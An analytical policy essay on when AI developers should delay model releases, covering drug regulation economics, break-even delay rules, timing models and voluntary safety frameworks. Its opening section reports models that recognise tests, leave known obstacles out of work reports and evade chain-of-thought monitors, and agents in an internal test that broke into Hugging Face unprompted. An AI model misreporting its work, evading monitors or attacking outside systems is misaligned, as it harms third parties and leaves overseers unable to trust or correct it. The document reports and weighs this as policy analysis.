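Before the release, OpenAI found that the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) than their predecessor. It changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, and Mowshowitz thinks this partly fixed the problem. In this case, the company learned from an error before it affected any customers.

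Some of the other results bear on whether OpenAI will notice the next mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most tests of good behavior. Mowshowitz considers that a bad sign, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models become more aware of them. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

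OpenAI had already answered part of this criticism in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and that the model was generally less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. The company conceded that the trend was serious and that it would need ways to check a model's behavior without relying on its written reasoning.

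OpenAI can only partly reverse a model's release. It could withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra from its servers, as it did with the GPT-4o update, but it could not recover stolen secrets or erase the abilities of a rival model trained on Astra's answers. Preventing this kind of training, called distillation, therefore protects OpenAI's ability to correct mistakes as well as its commercial interest.

OpenAI also released the models close together, launching GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. It can fix a fault that shows up within a week in time for the next model, but a fault that takes six months to appear may be in both models and in whatever OpenAI releases in the spring. The AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy results two weeks after the launch, when customers were already using the model.

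### Private lessons and public errors

OpenAI therefore only partly follows Wildavsky's recommendation. The company learns from releases below its thresholds and relies on anticipation above them. Its framework describes experience with earlier releases as an important source of information about existing risks, but does not treat that experience as enough for new kinds of severe harm.

Wildavsky and Weiner's exception supports OpenAI, at least for biological weapons, because nobody can recover the lives lost in an epidemic. Cyberattacks are a harder case because most victims can restore their systems, so a critic could reasonably say that OpenAI should learn about them from limited use as well as from tests. OpenAI did run a trial of GPT-6 Astra, but limited it by giving the most advanced functions to a small group of testers first.

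His objection to prescribing the "safest" practice in advance is stronger against a statute than against a company policy. OpenAI changed its launch procedures within days of the GPT-4o mistake, faster than any legislature could have acted. But a company can also weaken its own policy easily, and outsiders have to rely on it to learn the right lesson from its mistakes.

Those outsiders learn very little from a model that only the developer's staff can use. Part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is that society needs time to adapt, and people cannot adapt to a system they have never seen. OpenAI itself learns a good deal from internal use. It compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model on more than 54,000 simulated tasks like those its staff give its coding agents, and it modeled the monitoring it gave customers on the system it used internally. The company replies that it shares the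 results through safety reports, published accounts of incidents and outside testing. These are useful, but OpenAI chooses most of what goes into them, and its framework allows it to redact details to protect safety or its intellectual property.

A model's errors can also harm outsiders before the model is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, and OpenAI had not told them to attack it. A jogger accepts the risk of a heart attack in return for better health, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. A hospital that criminals attacked with the help of a released model would not have agreed either. Even ChatGPT's users, who had chosen the product, did not choose the GPT-4o update.

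OpenAI has several replies to this. Altman argued in 2023 that gradual release gives the public more influence than it would have if a company worked in secret and then released something far more powerful. Another reply is that OpenAI does stop when it has to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying during the August slowdown that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities got ahead of safety. OpenAI chose that slowdown itself, unlike the earlier delay of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested.

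Gradual deployment probably gives people more say than secrecy would. But people who have time to react to a decision have not necessarily consented to it, and a company that promises to stop when it sees danger still decides how much danger other people should accept. OpenAI partly concedes this by asking governments to set security requirements for frontier developers. It also wants governments to require organizations that use AI to secure their own systems, and to help pay for stronger public defenses. Wildavsky would have liked the emphasis on making society harder to hurt. But under these proposals, people who had no part in OpenAI's decisions would bear some of the cost of preparing for its mistakes.

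## The cost of waiting: weighing delayed benefits against avoided harm

When a developer holds a model back, other people also lose its benefits. A hospital that could have used the model to find flaws in its network stays exposed to attack, and patients wait longer for any treatment the model would have helped researchers discover. Advocates of permissionless innovation complain that people who favor restrictions don't count these losses. Their best evidence comes from medicines and crops, where economists have tried to measure the losses caused by delay.

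### Losses that nobody sees

In an 1850 essay, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat imagined a boy who breaks a shopkeeper's window. Onlookers say the accident at least gives the glazier work, and the glazier does earn six francs. But the shopkeeper might have spent that money on new shoes, and nobody notices the sale the shoemaker lost.

The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* applies Bastiat's story to AI, arguing that if governments regulate it, people will never know what inventors and investors would otherwise have done. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further and claims that slowing AI down causes deaths. Bastiat's story is a good reason to look for hidden losses, but it doesn't show how large they are. Regulation's benefits can also be hidden, because nobody sees the people who would have died if a dangerous product had gone on sale.

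Risk-risk analysis, which John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), compares the danger a policy is meant to reduce (the target risk) with any danger it creates or worsens (a countervailing risk). Graham and Wiener asked whether the two risks were of the same kind and fell on the same people. Suppose a developer withholds a model to prevent cyberattacks. If criminals break into a hospital that could have used the model to protect itself, the harm is of the same kind but has different victims. If withholding the model delays a cancer drug, both the harm and the victims differ, and the comparison is much harder. Graham and Wiener also recommended looking for options that reduce both risks.

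### American drugs after 1962

Before 1962, American drug companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if the agency did not reject the application within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market, but doctors had received more than 2.5 million tablets to try on patients. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that ten deformed babies were born to women who took the tablets early in pregnancy. Congress responded by requiring well-controlled studies to show that a drug worked, putting human trials under the agency's supervision and ending automatic approval.

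In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the 1962 US drug amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. He assumed that companies introduce more drugs when demand for medical care grows, fitted that relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16.

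The missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman tested for that. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference. He estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300 million to $400 million because fewer new drugs and less information reached them, and about $50 million more because existing drugs faced less competition. The net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

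Peltzman's work on safety was far more speculative. He thought the amendments probably hadn't prevented many disasters or delayed any extraordinary advance so far. But he suggested that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major new drugs sooner.

The study's biggest weakness is that Peltzman blamed the amendments for the entire gap between the predicted and actual numbers of drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas discuss several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies may have made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Better science was making safety tests more thorough and more expensive, and companies might have run many of them anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing",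 this fear would have reduced the number of venturesome new drugs.

Grabowski and colleagues compared America with Britain, which had experienced the same things but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. New drugs became rarer in Britain too, so regulation was probably not the only cause of the American decline. But much of the British decline was in drugs discovered in America, so American rules may have contributed to it. Britain's own, milder safety reviews began in 1963 and had no measurable effect on how many new drugs British companies' research produced. The American amendments probably reduced innovation, but by less than Peltzman thought.

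Critics of the FDA also had trouble naming good drugs that Americans were missing. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Peltzman mentioned practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain that some asthma patients tolerated better than the American alternative. It later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. In its defense, the agency told the senators that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective, but a senior official conceded the next year that some foreign drugs would be modest improvements.

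In 1992 Congress shortened the wait without abolishing the tests by letting the agency charge drug companies fees in exchange for meeting deadlines. Mulligan cites a 2008 study that found large benefits for consumers and very little reduction in safety.

### Golden Rice in India

Scientists developed a prototype of Golden Rice in 1999 by adding two genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what India lost by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012.

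They started from earlier research, which estimated that India loses 2.3 million healthy life years annually to vitamin A deficiency. They used its pessimistic scenario for how much the rice would help, valued a healthy year at $500 and discounted future benefits at 3% a year. The rice would have been worth $2,763.8 million if India had introduced it in 2002. Introducing it in 2012 would have reduced that to $2,056.5 million, so the delay cost about $707 million. India also lost 1.42 million healthy life years to the delay, or just over two million without discounting.

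Another figure in the paper, $199 million a year, is the smallest cost that the Indian government must have feared from the rice for its delay to make sense, not the annual loss from the delay. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed a 50% chance that the fear would prove groundless and an average wait of ten years to find out. Waiting was worth about $1.07 billion under these assumptions, because India might still introduce the rice later. Introducing it immediately was worth $2.76 billion minus the feared cost. Waiting was therefore better only if the feared cost was above $1.7 billion, which comes to $199 million a year over a decade.

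This calculation suggests why opponents raise new objections just before a decision, though it doesn't show whether the fear was reasonable. Waiting is more attractive to officials the sooner they expect an answer, and each new objection can start another wait.

The weakest assumption is that Golden Rice would have been ready in 2002, since nobody had a variety that farmers could plant then. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected one by that date and that regulation slowed them down. Breeders had to get a single genetic change approved and then cross it into local varieties, instead of engineering many varieties at once. This explanation is plausible, but early versions also contained much less beta-carotene than later ones, so some of the delay was ordinary development.

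Critics also argue that other remedies, such as supplements and better diets, make Golden Rice unnecessary. The reply to this is stronger, because vitamin A deficiency was still common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa after those remedies had existed for years. But the two economists write that misguided regulation of Golden Rice has cost "billions of dollars", which is more than their own cautious estimate for India supports.

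The Philippines permitted commercial planting in July 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice (2024), the government institute responsible for the crop. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the country's Supreme Court was still reviewing the ruling in December 2025.

### A break-even rule for delay

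Both studies measure the benefits lost through delay much better than the harm that delay may have prevented. Anyone deciding whether to wait needs to compare the two. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which waiting reduces the probability of a harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *b* be the benefit lost each month, *m* the number of months, and *R* the expected cost of any new risk that the delay creates. Delay pays if:

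Δ*p* × *H* > *b* × *m* + *R*

Suppose a model would bring benefits of $1 billion a month but could cause $500 billion in harm, and its developer is considering a three-month delay. If the delay creates no new risk, it costs $3 billion, which is 0.6% of the possible harm. The delay is therefore justified only if it reduces the probability of the harm by more than 0.6 percentage points. A fall from 2% to 1% would be enough, but a fall to 1.5% would not.

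The result changes a great deal with the inputs. Each row below changes one thing about the example and leaves the rest alone:

| Change to the example | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 points |
| The delay lasts a year | 2.4 points |
| The benefit is $10 billion a month | 6 points |
| The harm is $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya did | 30 points |
| The harm is $5 trillion | 0.06 points |
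| The delay adds a 0.2-point chance of another $500 billion harm | 0.8 points |
| A limited release preserves 80% of the benefit | 0.12 points |

The last row helps explain why developers like staged releases. If a developer can keep most of the benefit while it waits, even a small reduction in risk is worth the delay.

People can easily get the inputs wrong in ways that favor their own side. The benefit should be the new model's improvement over what people would use in the meantime, which for most tasks is the previous model. An advocate of speed who counts everything the new model can do will exaggerate the benefit lost by waiting. Advocates of caution make a similar mistake if they count all of the model's danger instead of only the part that the delay removes. A developer that waits three months without improving its safeguards may gain nothing. If the chance of the harm was only 0.5%,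 no three-month delay could be worthwhile in the original example, because the delay would have to lower that chance by 0.6 percentage points.

A delay can pass the test as a whole and still be too long. Suppose safety work lowers the risk by 0.5 points in the first month, 0.25 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The total of 0.8 points exceeds the required 0.6, and a three-month delay leaves society $1 billion better off. But a two-month delay would leave it $1.75 billion better off, because the third month prevents only $250 million of expected harm and costs $1 billion. A developer should therefore ask at the end of each month whether another month of delay is worth it.

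### Who waits for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, 50 at first and later 200, in a program called Project Glasswing. In June it announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards around the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Shortly afterward, a federal order interrupted the rollout of both models.

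R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026), by Ed Tarnowski, argues that this kind of restriction leaves banks, hospitals and utilities vulnerable for longer. Tarnowski says attackers will keep working on better tools whether or not American companies slow down, so he thinks the debate should be about "who gets to them first". In terms of the break-even rule, he is claiming that *R* is large.

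Tarnowski also argues that the restriction does little to keep such abilities from attackers. On CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, while Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Aisle, a security start-up, gave eight cheap, openly available models the code containing one of the best-known flaws Mythos had discovered, and all eight found it.

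Aisle's test is weaker evidence than it seems. Its models looked at the relevant code, while someone searching for unknown flaws must decide where to look among millions of lines. Finding a flaw is also easier than turning it into a working attack. Mythos also failed about half as often as Opus on CyberGym, which is a real difference.

Tarnowski's two arguments are also in tension. If cheap models can find the same flaws, the restriction prevents few attacks, but it also does little harm, because a hospital waiting for Mythos can use one of those models instead. If Mythos is far better than anything else, defenders lose more by waiting, but criminals would also gain more from a general release. A strong case against the restriction needs a reason why defenders would benefit more than attackers if both got the model on the same day.

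Giving 50 well-chosen organizations early access can protect many defenders outside that group, because when a software company fixes a flaw, it protects every customer who installs the update. But a hospital doesn't benefit if none of the 50 maintains its old or custom-built software. Attackers can also study an update to find out what it fixes, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Early access for others may therefore leave these defenders less safe for a while.

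An example with invented numbers shows how close the decision could be. Suppose that three months of patching before general release would cut the chance of an attack that would do $500 billion in damage by 0.7 percentage points, which is worth $3.5 billion. If giving selected users early access preserves half of a $1 billion monthly benefit, the restriction costs $1.5 billion over the three months. Suppose also that attackers with their own models are 0.2 points more likely to cause the same harm because other defenders are still waiting for access. That adds $1 billion to the cost and leaves a net benefit of $1 billion. If the increase is 0.5 points instead, it adds $2.5 billion and the restriction has a net cost of $500 million. The result depends on how soon attackers would have a comparable model, which Anthropic could only guess.

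Later events do not settle it. By September, patching had reached a record pace without a comparable rise in attacks. That is consistent with early access having worked, but also with attackers having been slow.

### Three models of when to slow down

Economists and philosophers have developed more elaborate versions of this comparison for AI as a whole. All of them can support either speed or caution, depending on the assumptions.

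The Stanford economist Charles Jones published a model of this tradeoff in 2024. As Bostrom (2026) summarizes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. In Jones's main example, the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner should stop when another year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk of death then cancels out the benefit of 10% growth. Jones assumes that this ratio starts at six.

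How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they grow richer. This is usually represented by a number, γ, which is higher when they lose interest faster. If γ is 1, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer if they survive a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of roughly 4%. Economists consider both values reasonable. However, the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also helps people live longer, because more life is what people value most.

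Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may be dangerous, and industries that adopt it may be unable to abandon it later. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, because people become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not pay for all the damage.

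Adoption should still speed up as the evidence improves, so their result isn't a case for stopping. It also relies on people learning about the danger as time passes. If they could learn only by using the technology, some early use would be worth the risk as an experiment, much as Wildavsky argued.

Bostrom, the philosopher who had argued that humanity cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, now makes the strongest case against a long wait. He compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and give them 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when:

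(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is that high mainly because success is assumed to give people a lifespan of 1,400 years. If it gave them 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Developers can delay a launch rather than choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long they should wait while safety research reduces the risk. The longest delays make sense when research moves at a moderate pace, because a short wait is enough if it is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. He expects the most useful research to happen once the dangerous system exists and people can study it directly. Under many assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He also finds that adjusting the delay in response to safety tests works better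 than fixing it in advance, because developers can launch quickly when the tests go well and wait longer when they do not. Capability thresholds follow similar logic, although AI companies apply theirs to much weaker systems.

Bostrom's framework counts only people who are already alive. In the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyze timing from the viewpoint of minimizing existential risk, but left that for later. The omission matters because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would do them very little harm. Even people alive today would disagree about the best date, since a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer than a sick 80-year-old. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present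 circumstances.

Bostrom says that his models do not imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less scrupulous developers. Computing power could keep accumulating during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterward. A government might build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause. All of these belong in *R*, but the last applies only to mandates. For a single company that delays one model for a month, the main risk is that work moves to less scrupulous developers.

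### Who gets the blame and who pays

Peltzman, Wesseler and Zilberman all studied government decisions, and there is good reason to expect governments to wait too long. When an official approves a drug that hurts people, the victims' families can testify and reporters know whom to blame. People who die because a drug is late have usually never heard of it. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that Congress had held too many hearings criticizing approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman describes an official who could block heart drugs and thought there were generally enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

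The preference for visible victims can also lead to too little protection. Seidman points out that people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner, but comparatively little for each life they could save by making mines safer. Politicians may likewise neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe because it has no victims yet.

A company's incentives differ from society's because it loses revenue as soon as it delays a product, while other people bear most of the loss if the product causes a disaster. In the original example, society breaks even when a three-month delay lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Suppose the developer would have earned 30% of the lost benefit, or $900 million, and would pay for only 10% of the harm, or $50 billion. The developer would break even at $900 million divided by $50 billion, or 1.8 points. A three-month delay that lowered the risk by between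 0.6 and 1.8 points would therefore benefit society but lose the developer money.

Competition can widen the gap between what a company loses from a delay and what its customers lose. If a rival sells a similar model, customers who switch lose very little during the delay, but the company loses their business for that period and perhaps permanently. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish developers would rationally accept greater risks than humanity should, even if they value their own survival. A new safety technique could therefore increase the total danger by persuading a reckless developer that its system was safe enough to launch.

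The history of medicine supports this view of companies. Seidman writes that drug manufacturers made broader claims and gave less information about hazards in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States. Doctors and patients could not easily check what the manufacturers told them, and concern for reputation was not enough to stop the manufacturers from misleading them.

Companies can still be too cautious about some things. A developer loses almost nothing when its model refuses a student's harmless question about viruses, but a single alarming answer could make the news the next day. A developer in this position behaves much like Schmidt's agency. But the pressure to hurry is strongest for major model releases, because much more revenue is at stake.

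The evidence from drugs and rice is therefore strongest against mandatory official approval, and it doesn't easily apply to a company's own decision to wait. A company that delays a valuable model is usually acting against a financial interest in releasing it, which is some evidence, though not proof, that it takes the danger seriously. Delay can also benefit the company, because calling a model too dangerous for the public is good advertising, and large customers may pay well for access that their competitors lack.

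When a government informally asks a company for a delay, the official's incentives are closer to a regulator's. The official avoids blame for an attack, loses no revenue, and may not have to publish a reason or meet a deadline. The company has a reason to object but may not want to offend a government that can regulate it. Peltzman's worry about excessive delay could therefore apply more strongly to a request than to a statute.

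## Soft law and self-regulation as the doctrine's own alternative

Thierer's case against advance regulation leaves open who should control a dangerous technology in the meantime. He prefers self-regulation and voluntary precautions by businesses to government mandates, so he gives much of that control to the companies that make the technology.

His reason is that people who manage a risk locally face different choices from a government that manages it for everybody. If OpenAI holds back a model unnecessarily, its customers can buy a competitor's, and OpenAI can change its mind the next week, but customers can't switch to a competitor when a regulator makes the same mistake for the whole industry.

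Thierer also wants companies to employ people who look for problems before a product goes on sale. He cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that privacy staff work best when the business units trust them as insiders and involve them early. He says the same approach suits safety and security. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits this description quite well.

Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the precautionary principle as the default for AI but writes that it can "help guide the governance" of the technology in a broader sense. He calls it wise to build good practices into a system's design and to keep humans involved at critical stages, as long as regulators don't always impose these measures from above. A safety framework fits that advice. He could still tell a developer that it had set a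 threshold too low, but he would be advising the developer on how to use its freedom.

### The soft-law program

Soft law creates expectations that no government can directly enforce. It includes official guidance, industry standards, codes of conduct and informal consultations. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, contrasts it with hard law, which a government adopts through formal procedures and can enforce.

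Hagemann, Skees and Thierer (2018), in *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, argue that soft law has already become the main way the United States governs many new technologies, including drones and advanced medical devices. They attribute this to the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than legislators and agencies can respond. They expect the trend to continue "for better or worse" and suggest ways to limit its risks.

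Ryan Hagemann's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*, published by the American Action Forum, explains how the process should work. A federal agency usually invites companies, academics and civil society groups to a series of meetings, known as a multistakeholder process, where they try to agree on guidelines or best practices. Their broad agreement makes the result legitimate. The government remains ready to step in if self-regulation fails badly.

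Thierer's main example is self-driving cars. He recounts that in 2016 the federal highway safety agency considered banning the sale of highly automated vehicles until it had assessed their safety. The Department of Transportation instead developed voluntary guidelines through workshops and working groups, and had reached a third version by 2018.

Thierer's 2023 plan for AI is similar. Two federal agencies that already work on technology policy and standards would form a standing group to bring the parties together when problems arose. Professional bodies would write ethical codes, and companies would voluntarily hire auditors. Consumer protection law, the courts and insurance would deal with companies that broke their promises or hurt people.

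Safety frameworks fit the usual definition of soft law, except where a statute such as California's SB 53 makes them binding. But they lack the broad process that Hagemann thinks makes soft law legitimate. He cites Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who wanted public interest groups to see all the information a regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and have the same power to sue as the regulator. A company's own framework gives outsiders none of these rights.

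Some free-market writers distrust soft law because it gives officials too much power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation* warns that informal guidance can become law in practice without the procedural safeguards that apply to formal regulations. This objection is serious when an agency writes or promotes the guidance, but much weaker when a company writes a policy for itself.

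### If a company broke its own framework

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model above a cybersecurity threshold without strong safeguards. It then releases one without them, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Thierer's backstops would affect the developer in different ways.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To show deception, its lawyers would compare the company's public promise with what it did and argue that the difference mattered to customers. They could do this before anyone attacked a hospital. To show unfairness, they would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the product's benefits did not outweigh. This would be much harder before an attack, because the commission's policy excludes merely speculative harm.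 The commission already polices claims about AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) mentions the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer.

The FTC would first have to find out what had happened, and most of the evidence would be in the company's internal tests. The company's promises may also be too vague to enforce easily. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and it could argue that almost any serious effort met that standard. The first penalty might also be mild. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the commission to recover money, so a first case often ends in an order to change the company's conduct. Large fines usually follow only if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

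Other agencies can order a recall. Thierer's example is Tesla's recall of its self-driving software in February 2023, when the company updated more than 300,000 cars over the internet. A developer could withdraw a model from its own servers just as easily. But the agencies with recall powers cover cars, medical devices and consumer products, and probably none of them could recall a general-purpose model sold mainly to businesses.

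The hospital could also sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused its losses. The framework would help the hospital show the failure to take reasonable care. A court need not treat a company's internal policy as the legal standard, but a company cannot easily call a precaution unreasonable after promising to take it. BBB National Programs notes that courts and regulators often use voluntary standards as reference points in this way.

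The other steps would be harder. The hospital was not a customer, and the criminals chose to attack it. The developer would say that the criminals could have used another model. Many courts also refuse to make a careless company compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Unfortunately, using a framework as evidence also makes a detailed promise riskier for a company than a vague one.

Contract law would mainly help large customers. A bank or government department could insist on a contract requiring the developer to follow its own framework, and could sue if the developer did not. Ordinary users accept standard terms that usually limit the developer's liability. The hospital in this example has no contract with the developer.

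An insurer might act earlier than anyone else. It could ask about a developer's safeguards before selling a policy, charge more if they were weak, or refuse coverage. Thierer points out that insurers' demands have already pushed many organizations to improve their cybersecurity. But if the developer had lied about its safeguards, the insurer might cancel the policy, leaving less money for the hospital to claim.

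Marchant argues in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such indirect enforcement can solve at least part of the problem. Besides insurers and the FTC, he mentions journals that could refuse to publish researchers who ignore a code and funders that could refuse to pay them. Journals and funders have little power over a frontier developer, which pays for its own research and can announce the results on its website.

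A developer could avoid most of these remedies by rewriting its framework before releasing the model. It would then have kept its current promise, and the FTC would struggle to show deception. Privacy law offers a partial precedent for enforcing the old promise. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had collected customers' data under a promise not to share it, then changed its policy and rented the data out. But those customers had handed over their data in reliance on the old promise. Neither the hospital nor a person who starts using a model after the developer publishes the new framework has given up anything in reliance on the old one.

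### How well companies have kept voluntary promises

Most soft-law programs for AI have not mentioned any means of enforcement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 programs published between 2001 and 2019 and classified them using up to 107 variables and themes. Their Brookings paper, *How soft law is used in AI governance*, reports that governments created 36% of the programs, and that about 30% of all the programs publicly mentioned a way to enforce or implement them.

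Even 30% may be too high, because an internal committee could count as a mechanism and the survey recorded what organizations wrote, not what they did. The survey also ended four years before the first safety framework appeared. The frameworks are better than most of the surveyed programs in that they set out who reviews a decision and what happens next. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* is more hopeful, concluding from the same survey that soft law works better when it has credible indirect enforcement and people consider it legitimate.

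The chemical industry provides better evidence about compliance. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the industry's American trade association started Responsible Care, a program that committed its members to safety and environmental codes of practice. At first the program had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

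King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical companies inside and outside the program, using plants' reports of their toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for differences between plants. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Later research that adjusted for the kind of company that joins also did not find that the program reduced pollution. In several versions of that analysis, members' plants did 7% to 9% worse than the comparison plants.

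Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why such programs are fragile. When one company has an accident, the public blames the whole industry, so every company wants the others to be careful. But a careless company can improve its image just by joining a program, and then make little effort. Companies that stay out also benefit if the industry's reputation improves. AI developers face similar temptations, since a disaster at one would probably bring new laws for all.

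In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a chemical industry spokesman replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security program with third-party verification. This was a fair answer to criticism based on old data, but it also conceded much of the point, because the industry was adding the kind of outside check the original program had lacked.

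King and Lenox could do their study because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic emissions. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, so researchers mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments introduced in 2023. It used a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The top six companies, which all scored at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety.

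The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, but outsiders then can't tell a company with excellent security from one with none. The researchers blamed the design of the commitments. Many were too vague to establish what would fulfill them, and the White House had created no way to monitor them or report progress to the public.

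The scores show that companies can sign the same document and then give the public very different amounts of evidence that they meant to honor it. They can't show that the commitments changed any company's behavior, since OpenAI might have acted the same way without signing.

### Anthropic's revision and the resident evaluators

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy more than it could have changed a law. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped its original promise to pause unilaterally if its protections fell behind. It instead promised more disclosure, including regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. It described these goals as targets rather than hard commitments.

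Besides its argument about less careful rivals, Anthropic said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. Both claims may well be right. But Anthropic could have made the argument about rivals in 2023, when it promised to pause anyway. By 2026 its models were much more capable, and keeping the promise was much more likely to require a sacrifice.

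An earlier change is harder to defend. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules than it had applied to any previous model. Eight days before the release, it amended those rules so that they no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic relaxed it just as it was about to take effect.

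Anthropic had given up the promise, but nine months after version 3.0 it still paused the general release of new advanced models. This supports Thierer's belief that companies can be careful without orders from a regulator. It doesn't show that the written policy made Anthropic careful, and outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy.

Outsiders got a better view of both leading developers in the fall. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

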